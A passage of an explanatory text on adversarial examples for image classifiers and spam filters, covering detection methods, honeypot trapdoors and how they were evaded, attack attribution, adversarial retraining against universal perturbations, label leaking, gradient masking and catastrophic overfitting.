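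Changing an attack's settings can defeat a detector. Shan and colleagues also tested LID, which relies on geometric differences between clean and perturbed inputs inside the network. It detected 81% to 91% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on four data sets. When they raised the attack's confidence setting from 0 to 50, which pushes each picture further past the point where its label changes, LID detected fewer than 2%.

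In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) report more consistent results with a different approach. They make a second version of each picture by rounding every pixel value to a neighbouring prime number, up or down according to a secret key. A value of 38, for instance, becomes either 37 or 41. Their detector then finds the picture's nearest neighbours among reference pictures, once using the classifier's internal representation and once using the rounded version. It looks for a mismatch between the two results, because a perturbation moves the picture towards the wrong class in the internal representation but usually has less effect on its position among the rounded pictures.

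On CIFAR-10, the detector distinguished clean from perturbed pictures with more than 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 attacks. The exception was Gaussian blur, at 85.7%, because blurring distorts both versions of the picture in similar ways. For universal patterns, the detector was 97.8% accurate, compared with 53.7% for feature squeezing. This comparison doesn't separate held-out attacks from those used to train the detector, so it doesn't show how well the detector would work on a new attack.

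Kaul and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the detector worked and optimised against it, but did not have the key. Detection fell to between 84% and 90%, which is respectable for the field, given that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes breaking all the detection methods that existed at the time. But like the rectifying network, this defence depends on a secret. The guarantees in their paper's title also rest on assumptions about how the network responds to small changes, and Kaul and colleagues caution that they hold only locally, around a given picture.

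### Identifying the attack algorithm

A defender has to know which algorithm produced an attack before they can reproduce it for retraining. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network can identify the algorithm from the perturbed picture. They perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures with five attacks: PGD, a patch attack, two versions of Carlini–Wagner, and DeepFool, which searches for a small change that moves a picture across the classifier's decision boundary. They then trained a network to name the attack used on each picture or label the picture as clean.

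Given only the picture, the network was right 57.5% of the time. It recognised 12.0% of clean pictures, worse than guessing among the six options. When Souri and colleagues also supplied the true perturbation, overall accuracy rose to 94.2%. A defender would not normally have the true perturbation, so Souri and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct the clean picture, then subtracted the reconstruction from the received picture. With this estimate, accuracy was again 94.2%.

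Isolating the perturbation helps because the scene accounts for most of the variation in the image. Suppose the brightness of a scene has a standard deviation of 40 levels, and the attack moves every pixel up or down by 8. The variances are 40² = 1,600 and 8² = 64, so the perturbation accounts for about 4% of the total variance. If the defender can reconstruct the scene with a typical error of 5 levels, subtracting the reconstruction leaves a variance of 5² = 25 from the scene and 64 from the perturbation, so the perturbation makes up about 72% of what remains.

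The estimated perturbation contains no new information, because the defender computes it from the picture. A network that receives only the picture could in principle learn to do the subtraction itself, but training often fails to achieve this. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) trained networks to identify both the attack and its size limit, a choice among 17 classes. With the picture alone, average accuracy was 54.8%, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points between training runs. With the true perturbations, it was 99.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points.

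Nicholson and Emanuele also tried a much simpler way to estimate the perturbation: they compressed each received picture as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, and subtracted the result from the received picture. A network trained on these differences was right 85.1% of the time. When they added several weaker attacks to the data, accuracy fell to 72.1%, while a network given the true perturbations still reached 97.2%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from poor estimates of the perturbation rather than from similarity between the attacks.

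Souri and colleagues had a similar problem with Tiny ImageNet, a more varied collection with 200 classes. The estimated perturbation gave 85.5% accuracy there, compared with 95.7% for the true one. Reconstruction also repaired Tiny ImageNet pictures less well than CIFAR-10 pictures. On CIFAR-10, it raised a classifier's accuracy on PGD-perturbed pictures from 2.1% to 90.9%, close to the 94.0% for clean pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 0.3% to only 37.8%, compared with 65.1% for clean pictures.

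Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, found that a network could often identify both the algorithm and the model an attacker had used to compute a perturbation. The attack's settings were harder to identify, and in some tests the network could not distinguish FGSM attacks with different values of ε. The researchers suggest that this kind of evidence could help investigators trace an attack to a particular group. Investigators would also need other evidence, because anyone can download the common attack programs.

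In all three studies, the researchers tested their networks on the same kinds of attack they had used for training. None of the networks could output "unknown", so they would have labelled a new attack as one they had been trained on. A defender who trusted that label could retrain against the wrong attack.

### Planting a pattern for attackers to find

Defenders can also try to decide in advance what an attack will look like. A honeypot, in computer security, is a decoy meant to attract intruders, such as a server that holds no real data. Shan and colleagues put the decoy inside the classifier. For each label yₜ they choose a small pattern Δ, such as five faint squares of 3 by 3 pixels, which they call a trapdoor. They then train the network to minimise

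L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + Δ, yₜ)

The first term is the usual loss on ordinary pictures. The second is small when the network gives the label yₜ to any picture that contains the trapdoor. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

An attacker who wants the network to label a picture of a cat as "truck" follows the gradient towards "truck", and the trapdoor for that label offers an easy way to get there. The resulting perturbation produces much the same activity inside the network as the trapdoor does. Shan and colleagues record the average activity for pictures that contain the trapdoor and use it as a signature. They compare the activity for each new input with this signature using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in exact proportion, and raise an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

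With a trapdoor for every label, this method caught at least 94% of perturbed pictures at a false-positive rate of 5%, and at least 88.3% at a rate of 2%, across six attacks and four data sets. The trapdoors reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 1.04%. Shan and colleagues also proved that a perturbation which closely imitates the trapdoor's effect inside the network will very probably succeed. They did not prove that every successful perturbation must imitate that effect, and they acknowledge that an attacker might find one that does not.

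Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, found a way around the honeypot defence, which detects attacks by their signature, in about two and a half hours. His program alternates between two tasks. While the classifier still labels the picture correctly, the program moves the picture towards an error, in a direction chosen not to make it more detectable. Once the label is wrong, the program moves the picture away from the signature. With no pixel shifted by more than 8 levels, the detector caught none of the perturbed pictures, even at a false-positive rate of 10%.

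The detector now scored perturbed pictures as less suspicious than clean ones about 98% of the time. The defender could catch them by reversing the rule and flagging pictures with unusually low similarity to the signature, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an ordinary score. Keeping the signature secret doesn't help much either. Carlini showed that an attacker can estimate it by running a standard attack on many pictures and averaging the resulting activity. The estimate is good because the honeypot is designed to draw standard attacks towards the signature, and it does.

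Shan and colleagues confirmed that Carlini's attacks broke the basic version. They proposed checking a different random selection of neurons each time and planting several trapdoors for each label. Carlini did not analyse the amended defence. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later described an attack that evaded a version with randomly selected neurons, and the designers of the defence confirmed that the attack worked.

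### How many alarms are correct?

The answer depends partly on how rare attacks are. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 99% of attacks. In a million inputs, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 harmless inputs, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it flags about 10 harmless inputs, and about 91% of its alarms are correct. Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one correct alarm per million inputs.

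By this measure, many published results are far from practical use. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the honeypot's detection rate of 94% and false-positive rate of 5% mean that only about one alarm in 530 would be correct, even against attackers unaware of the defence. Akhtar and colleagues report only a single accuracy figure, 98.5% on an even mix of clean and perturbed pictures, so their false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 3%. An exact hash match is trivial to evade, but its alarms are nearly always correct, so it is still useful when attacks are very rare.

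Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. If a detector flags none of N clean inputs, the defender can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/N. Confirming a rate below 0.001% would take about 300,000 clean inputs with no false alarms. A detector that flagged none of the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set could still have a false-positive rate of 0.03%, in which case only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

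The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged pictures. If it blocks them, a false-positive rate of 3% means losing 300 of every 10,000 clean pictures. If it repairs them, as Akhtar and colleagues' system does, most will still receive the right label. They estimate that unnecessary repairs reduce accuracy by 1–2%, which would add at most about 6 errors per 10,000 clean pictures if the flagged pictures are typical.

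## How does retraining on a known edit work?

A defender who can't reliably detect an edit or reverse it can still retrain the model. Suppose a spam filter keeps missing messages that contain Cyrillic look-alikes. The defender can retrain it in six steps:

1. Collect messages that contain the edit, and set some aside for testing. Without real samples, the defender might prepare the filter for a trick that nobody uses.
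2. Write the edit as a function that turns any message into an edited one. A filter trained only on the captured messages could memorise them. A function can supply a new version of every message, with different letters replaced each time.
3. Apply the function to the training messages and keep their labels. The defender should edit legitimate messages as well as spam, or the filter could learn that look-alikes always mean spam. The edit must also leave the right answer unchanged, since otherwise the filter would learn from wrong labels.
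4. Mix the edited messages with unedited ones, so that the filter doesn't get worse at classifying ordinary mail.
5. Train the filter on the mixture, usually starting from its current parameters and changing them in smaller steps than in the original training. This is quicker than starting again and reduces the risk of losing what the filter has already learned.
6. Test the filter on messages that it did not train on, with and without the edit. The defender should separate training and test messages before editing them. Otherwise an edited copy of a training message could end up in the test, and the results would look better than they should. The captured messages from step 1 belong in the test too, because they show whether the defender's function resembles the real edit.

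The function is little more than a lookup table for look-alike letters, but for noise computed from a gradient it is the attack algorithm itself, which the defender has to run on a model. Training on random noise is not an adequate substitute. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on pictures whose pixel values they had raised or lowered at random. At ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, it classified 35.0% of FGSM-perturbed pictures correctly, compared with 37.9% for a network trained only on clean pictures.

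### Mixing clean and perturbed pictures

Kurakin and colleagues were also the first to make adversarial training work on a collection as large as ImageNet. They trained on batches of m = 32 pictures and replaced k = 16 of them with perturbed versions. The training minimised

Loss = [ sum of L over clean pictures + λ · sum of L over perturbed pictures ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

with λ = 0.3. The denominator is 16 + 0.3 × 16 = 20.8, so the clean pictures carried 16/20.8, or 77%, of the weight and the perturbed ones 23%. Each batch had to contain both kinds. The likely reason is that the network used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network according to their average and spread in the current batch. Separate clean and perturbed batches would have received different rescaling.

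"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" (2016) describes a network trained on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures. The attack took one gradient step towards the label that the network rated least likely. It was preferred to FGSM, which uses the true label, because a network can learn to infer that label from the perturbation. At ε = 8, a network with ordinary training classified 27.2% of the attacked pictures correctly, and the network trained on the mixture classified 74.5%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. The network trained on the mixture still failed against iterative attacks.

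The robust network's training included perturbed pictures almost from the start, so it was not strictly a retrained network. When Kurakin and colleagues added the pictures later, a delay of 10,000 training steps out of about 150,000 made no significant difference, but longer delays, of up to 40,000 steps, reduced accuracy on the strongest perturbations by up to 4%.

In a separate set of runs, they varied the number of perturbed pictures in each batch of 32:

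| Perturbed pictures per batch | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 76.1% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.9% |

Including four perturbed pictures in each batch provided most of the protection without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. Removing all the clean pictures from training lowered that accuracy by almost two percentage points and gave no extra protection.

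The size of the perturbation also needs to vary. When Kurakin and colleagues used the same ε throughout training, the network became robust only to that ε, so they drew a new value between 0 and 16 for each picture, with small values more likely than large ones. A defender training a spam filter can similarly replace one letter in some messages and as many as possible in others.

### Why a stored pattern is not enough

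Kurakin and colleagues computed new perturbations at every training step, using the network's current parameters. Perturbing the training set once and reusing the stored result takes less computation. For look-alike letters, this loses only some variety, because the substitution rule doesn't depend on the filter's parameters. Gradient-based noise is computed from the network's parameters, so stored noise soon becomes outdated as training changes them.

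The difference is clear from what each kind of training minimises. With a single stored universal pattern δ₀, the defender solves

min over θ of [ average of L(θ, x + δ₀, y) ]

where the average runs over the training pictures. This objective contains no penalty for errors that any other pattern would cause. To cover every pattern within the size limit, the defender has to solve a min-max problem:

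min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ( average of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's best universal pattern against the current network, and the outer minimum is the defender's best response. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different δ for each picture.

Retraining on one stored pattern may give little protection against others, as a linear classifier shows. Suppose the classifier gives picture x the score w·x, and the pattern δ₀ raises every score by h. Training on pictures with and without δ₀ pushes this increase towards zero. The smallest change to the weights that makes it zero is to remove the part of w that points along δ₀. If another pattern of the same total size also raised the score by h before retraining, and its cosine similarity to δ₀ is c, it still raises the score by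 (1 − c)h afterwards. The universal patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues generated for one network had similarities of at most 0.1, so a new pattern would keep at least 90% of its effect.

Storing more patterns helps, up to a point. If every pair of patterns from a source has a similarity of 0.1 and the defender removes the effect of ten, an eleventh keeps 47% of its effect. But the attacker can do better than that eleventh pattern by computing one against the new weights.

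Real networks are more complicated, but VGG-F likewise remained vulnerable to a newly computed pattern after training on ten known ones. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) suggest in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that such networks overfit to a fixed set of patterns, learning to cope with them without becoming robust to others.

### Updating the pattern during training

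Computing a universal pattern from scratch for every batch would be far too slow, because a good pattern has to work on thousands of pictures. In universal adversarial training, Shafahi and colleagues avoid this by keeping one pattern throughout training and adjusting it a little at a time. For each batch, their program

1. adds the current pattern δ to every picture and updates the network's parameters to reduce the loss;
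2. computes how the average loss over the batch depends on δ, and updates the pattern to increase it: δ ← Π( δ + ε · sign(average gradient) ).

The next batch starts with the updated pattern. Mummadi and colleagues question whether a pattern updated this way can change as quickly as the network does. However, the step is large enough to move an entry of the pattern from +ε to −ε in two updates, so the pattern can change completely within two batches if the gradients point that way. Two batches may not contain enough pictures to give a reliable direction.

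This method produced the CIFAR-10 network that kept 91.8% accuracy against a new universal pattern. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 93.5%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues also trained a network on perturbations computed separately for each picture with seven steps of PGD, which are harder to defend against than universal patterns. That training took about four times as much computation as universal adversarial training, yet the network scored only 86.1% against universal patterns and 87.3% on clean pictures.

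The method was less successful with AlexNet, an older network, on ImageNet. Accuracy under a universal attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. A faster variant uses the same gradient calculation to update both the network and the pattern, so training takes hardly any longer than usual. It reached 28.3% under attack and 48.4% on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the faster variant lost less accuracy relative to the original method, with 86.1% under attack and no further loss on clean pictures.

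Both versions need a safeguard because the loss has no upper limit. An attack that maximises the average loss could concentrate on making the network extremely wrong about a few pictures while it still labels the rest correctly. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss for each picture when they compute universal patterns. Mummadi and colleagues independently arrived at the same solution and set the cap at −log 0.2, so the attack gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct label below 20%.

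### Sharing a perturbation among a few pictures

Mummadi and colleagues' shared adversarial training is a compromise between using a separate perturbation for each picture and using one for the whole training set. They divide each batch into groups of s pictures and use PGD to compute one perturbation for each group, following the average gradient across the group. They then add the perturbation to every picture in the group and train the network on the result. With s = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training.

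The perturbation for a group of 64 need not work on other pictures, so it may be a poor universal pattern. It is still useful for training because the loss it causes is an upper limit on the loss from a universal pattern:

universal ≤ groups of 64 ≤ groups of 8 ≤ separate perturbations

This holds if the attacker finds the best perturbation for each group and the large groups are made by merging small ones. An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for every 8 pictures could still use the same one for all 64 in a larger group, so the extra freedom never lowers the loss. Training that lowers one of the limits on the right therefore also limits the harm from universal patterns. A limit closer to the universal loss is better because less of the training goes towards resisting perturbations that a universal attacker could not use.

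To measure robustness, Mummadi and colleagues looked for the smallest ε at which a universal pattern made a network misclassify 75% of pictures. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, it was 14.9 levels out of 255. Training with groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 without reducing the clean accuracy of about 93%, or to 44.1 with a clean accuracy of 90%. Ordinary adversarial training came surprisingly close, with values about 5 levels lower at the same clean accuracy. These figures are upper limits, since a better search might find a smaller pattern that causes as many errors.

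The advantage also held on 200 classes of ImageNet. Groups of 32 raised the smallest damaging pattern from 8.4 to about 15 levels with almost no loss of clean accuracy. They raised it to 25.6 levels, which is plainly visible, when clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

Training that protects against universal patterns can weaken protection against perturbations made for one picture. Mummadi and colleagues tested this with a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, pedestrian and so on. The attacker tried to make it output the labels of a different street. The smallest universal pattern that achieved this measured 62.5 levels after ordinary adversarial training and 111.7 after shared training. For perturbations made for a single picture, the smallest measured 11 levels after ordinary adversarial training but only 5.9 after shared training.

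They attribute the reversal to a difference in what each attacker can do. An attacker who has the picture can add misleading shapes and weaken real edges. An attacker who makes a universal pattern can only add shapes, because they don't know where the edges will be. Shared training mostly prepares the network for added shapes.

### Keeping earlier attacks in the training pool

Fictitious play, which Pérolat and colleagues adapted from game theory, keeps every earlier attack in the training pool. It is meant to prevent cycles like the one in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, where retraining undid earlier protection and the spammer returned to old attacks.

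In the original form of fictitious play, each player responds to an equal mix of everything the other has done so far. The attacker computes a universal pattern that works against all the earlier networks on average, and the defender trains a new network on the clean pictures and all the earlier patterns. To classify a picture, the defender picks one of the stored networks at random. But storing dozens of networks takes a lot of memory.

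Pérolat and colleagues therefore train a single network to approximate the whole collection. They alternate between training it on the pool for thousands of steps and computing a new pattern, which they add to the pool. In the third round, when the pool contains clean pictures and two patterns, their formula gives the clean pictures 71% of the weight, the older pattern 21% and the newer one 8%. The newest pattern gets the least weight because the single network approximates several earlier networks, most of which were trained before that pattern existed. A defender facing an ongoing attack might prefer to give the newest pattern more weight.

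On CIFAR-10, with patterns of up to 16 levels, the resulting network was more robust than networks with ordinary or adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower than after ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, patterns of up to 8 levels hardly reduced its accuracy. Pérolat and colleagues tested the network on each new pattern before adding it to the pool, so the network had not yet trained on it. They did not measure how well the network resisted each earlier pattern, so these experiments don't show how much forgetting the pool prevented.

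The two groups disagree about ordinary adversarial training. Pérolat and colleagues found that it gave no protection against universal patterns of 16 levels, and thought this was because the patterns were so large. In Mummadi and colleagues' experiments, it protected better than fictitious play did. In one run, training on separate perturbations of only 4 levels raised the size of the smallest damaging universal pattern to 38 levels, with a clean accuracy of 89.7%. Mummadi and colleagues started from a trained network and tried many perturbation sizes, which may explain part of the difference, and they acknowledge that they did not reproduce Pérolat and colleagues' exact setup.

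Shafahi and colleagues' method keeps no earlier patterns. They test the finished network by computing the most damaging pattern they can find against it, which partly checks for forgetting. If an old pattern still worked, a perfect search would find one at least as harmful. Real searches are imperfect, so a defender should also test the retrained model on every stored pattern, which doesn't require computing new attacks.

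### Retraining without a sample of the attack

All these methods train on the attack or an approximation of it. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) instead trains on pictures that imitate a side effect that universal patterns have inside the network.

They found the side effect by measuring entropy, which is high when many neurons in a layer share the activity and low when a few dominate. To calculate it, they convert the layer's activations into positive numbers p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and compute

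H = −( p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

With four equally active neurons, each p is 0.25 and H is 1.39, using natural logarithms. If one neuron has a p of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, H is 0.17. Sun and colleagues found that, in the deep layers of the networks they studied, pictures with a universal pattern had much lower entropy than clean ones. They conclude that a few strong features from the pattern override the picture's many weaker features.

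The program alters clean pictures step by step, within the limit ε, to reduce the entropy of a deep layer. It then trains the network to label both the altered and the clean pictures correctly. The defender doesn't need a captured pattern or to know which label the attacker wants, and 5% of the original training data is enough.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on seven networks with targeted universal patterns, meant to make the network give one particular wrong label. They also tested other kinds of retraining, using the same number of clean pictures. The table shows averages over all seven networks for the original networks and Democratic Training, and over six for the rest. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed versions of a picture.

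| Retraining examples | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 79.4% | 12.6% | – |
| Ten stored universal patterns | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0.0 |
| Targeted PGD, separate for each picture | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 |
| Low-entropy pictures (Democratic Training) | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 |

TRADES gave better protection than Democratic Training but reduced clean accuracy far more. The stored patterns didn't reduce clean accuracy, so they may suit a defender who can't accept any loss. This comparison doesn't include universal or shared adversarial training, and small data sets may put ordinary adversarial training at a disadvantage.

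The results are also hard to compare with those of Shafahi and Mummadi and their colleagues, who computed new patterns against their finished networks, whereas the figures in the table are for patterns computed before retraining. The figures show that Democratic Training disables existing patterns, which is what a defender facing a static attacker needs.

Democratic Training also worked against four other methods of making universal perturbations, including one that places a visible patch over 2% of the picture. It reduced their average success rates to between 0.9% and 2.9%. *LymphNode* (2026) lists one of the four, stochastic gradient aggregation, among the newer methods that are effective at making patterns that transfer between models. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) instead uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of patterns and keeps the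 most effective. A defender who trains against one way of generating patterns should therefore test against others. Mummadi and colleagues did this with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original algorithm, and shared training still performed better.

### Computing time and clean accuracy

Most of the extra computing time goes to generating perturbations. An ordinary training step calculates the gradient of the loss once for each batch. Universal adversarial training calculates it twice, once for the network and once for the pattern. Seven-step PGD training calculates it eight times, seven for the perturbation and one for the network, which fits Shafahi and colleagues' estimate that PGD training takes four times as long as universal adversarial training.

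Mummadi and colleagues timed several defences on CIFAR-10. One pass through the training data took 189 seconds with shared or ordinary adversarial training, 3,118 seconds with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' retraining method and 3,840 seconds with fictitious play. Fictitious play took so long mainly because they computed a new pattern on every pass, using a slow algorithm. In Pérolat and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 settings for fictitious play, each round uses 10,000 training steps on 256 pictures each, then 20,000 attack steps on 100 pictures each. Each round therefore processes 2.56 million pictures for training and 2 million for the attack, so the attack adds roughly 80% to the computing time. Democratic Training took 19 minutes per network on average with one high-end graphics card, and 8 minutes for ResNet50, a large ImageNet network.

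Lost accuracy on clean inputs can be a greater drawback, because it lasts as long as the model is in use. Larger networks may lose less. When Kurakin and colleagues added layers to their network, the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training shrank from 0.8 to 0.6 percentage points, and accuracy under attack at ε = 8 rose slightly, to 75.6%.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Let g be the gain in accuracy on attacked inputs, l the loss on clean inputs and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Retraining reduces the total number of errors if p·g > (1 − p)·l, or

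p > l / (g + l)

For Kurakin and colleagues' smaller network at ε = 8, g is 47.3 points and l is 0.8, so retraining is worthwhile once attacks exceed 1.7% of inputs. For AlexNet with universal adversarial training, g is 38.1 and l is 6.9, so the threshold is 15%. Few systems face attacks that often, but errors under attack may do more harm than ordinary ones. If they do ten times as much harm, AlexNet's threshold falls to 1.8%.

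## Does a retrained model learn the task or learn to spot the edit?

A spam filter trained on Cyrillic look-alikes may catch them because it has learned to read "c[а]sh" as "cash", or because it has learned that Cyrillic letters inside Latin words mean spam. Including edited legitimate messages in the training data discourages this shortcut. The shortcut is harder to rule out when the perturbation comes from a gradient, because the attack algorithm may use the correct label to compute the perturbation, which can then reveal the label.

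### Label leaking

FGSM noise depends on the true label. Against Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s, the attack adds a fixed pattern to pictures of one digit and subtracts the same pattern from pictures of the other. A second model could therefore identify the digit from the pattern's sign alone, without using the handwriting. The sign would also be easy to detect, because a matched filter's outputs differ twice as much between pictures with the pattern added and pictures with it subtracted as between attacked and clean pictures.

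A deep network's gradient differs from picture to picture, so there is no single pattern to look for. Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless found that an ImageNet network can learn to infer the label from FGSM noise, an effect they call label leaking. They trained one network on FGSM and another on the one-step attack towards the least likely label, which doesn't use the true label. They then tested each network on the attack it had trained on:

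| Attack in training and testing | Clean pictures | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (uses the true label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

FGSM made the pictures easier to classify. At ε = 8, it cut the first network's error rate from 23.4% to 11.3%, so the network classified at least 12.1% of the test pictures correctly only when they were perturbed. An attacker would have no use for such a perturbation, and the 88.7% accuracy doesn't show how well the network would classify pictures with a harmful one.

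Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies a picture correctly after an attack that uses the true label, but wrongly after a corresponding attack that doesn't use it. By this definition, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits leaked only 79 labels in 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. The attack caused many more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leak. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose output is probably too varied for a network to recognise.

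### Failure against iterative attacks

Leaving the true label out of the attack prevents label leaking but doesn't make the network robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on the least-likely-label attack. At ε = 16, it classified about 74% of pictures correctly when the attack took one step, but only 1.5% when the attack took many small steps, compared with 0.7% for a network with ordinary training. The benefit against the many-step attack was larger but still modest at ε = 2, where the adversarially trained network scored 29.1% and the ordinary one 23.3%. Against an iterative version of FGSM at ε = 16, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one (23.2% against 25.9%).

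Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks. On ImageNet, this took a lot of computation, did not make the model robust, and significantly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. They suggest that much larger networks may be necessary.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined the same network and found that its gradient had become a poor guide for attackers. Training on a one-step attack reduces the loss at the point that the attack reaches, which need not be the largest loss within the limit. That loss can be low for two reasons:

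- Robust network: loss after one step ≈ largest possible loss, and both are low
- Masked gradient: loss after one step ≪ largest possible loss

The training objective is equally low in both cases.

An invented example with a single pixel shows how the second case can arise. Suppose the attacker may shift the pixel by any amount δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

L(δ) = 1 − 0.1δ + δ³

At δ = 0 the slope is −0.1, so FGSM shifts the pixel to −1. This lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.1. The most harmful shift is in the other direction, to +1, where the loss is 1.9. An iterative attack that starts at 0 and takes small steps stops near −0.18, where the loss is only 1.01. If it starts at a random point above 0.18, it reaches 1.9. About 41% of starting points lie in that range, so an attacker who tries ten random starting points has a 99.5% chance of finding the maximum.

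Tramèr and colleagues found a similar weakness in the real network. They attacked it and an ordinary network of the same design, Inception v3, with perturbations of up to 16 levels. The table shows how many pictures each network misclassified:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
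| One step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps, using the network's own gradient | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Perturbations from Inception v4 did more damage to the adversarially trained network than perturbations from the network's own gradient. A random step followed by a gradient step did more damage than two gradient steps, so the network's gradient at the original picture was less useful to an attacker than a random direction. That gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's, but it pointed in an unhelpful direction.

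The perturbations were also weaker against other networks. Those computed on the adversarially trained network made an undefended Inception v4 misclassify 31.1% of pictures, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore taught the network to recognise strong perturbations and also made the attack produce weaker ones. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designer intended.

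### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can set in suddenly. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to a collapse in which a network training on one-step attacks loses nearly all its robustness to iterative attacks. They wanted to train on one-step attacks because these take less computation. With the same speed-ups, one-step FGSM training on CIFAR-10 took 12 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 69.

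Their network trained on plain FGSM classified 85.2% of clean pictures correctly but none under a PGD attack with ε = 8. When they started FGSM from a random point within the limit, accuracy under PGD rose to 44.0%, or 46.1% with a slightly larger step. Training with PGD gave 50.7%. With an FGSM step of twice ε, accuracy under PGD collapsed again, even with a random start. Stopping plain FGSM training before the collapse left accuracy at 38.9% under PGD, but only 71.1% on clean pictures.

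Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse at around the 23rd pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point nearby. When alignment is 1, the gradient has the same direction throughout the permitted range, and FGSM finds the most harmful perturbation. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at a picture became almost unrelated to the gradient a short distance away.

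Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse even in a small network with a single layer of four filters, which are small pattern detectors that the network applies across the whole picture. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When they set it to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify particular filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

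Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disagree with Wong and colleagues about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to perturbations that move every pixel by the full ε, and it worked just as well (50.6% against 50.5%). They argue that a random start helps because it makes perturbations shorter on average. Consistent with this, when they stopped training early, plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels instead of 8 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4% against 45.6%). A random start also fails against larger perturbations, and at ε = 10 the network again ended with 0% accuracy under attack.

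After a collapse, the network can still do the task on clean pictures, sometimes better than before. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. Wheels, which help identify both cars and trucks, would be an example.

### How recent methods avoid the collapse

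Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for poor gradient alignment to the training loss:

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

where η is a random shift within the limit. Training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. They saw no collapse even at ε = 32. However, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, report that all three of their GradAlign runs collapsed at ε = 16. The two groups used slightly different networks, and it isn't clear whether that explains the disagreement.

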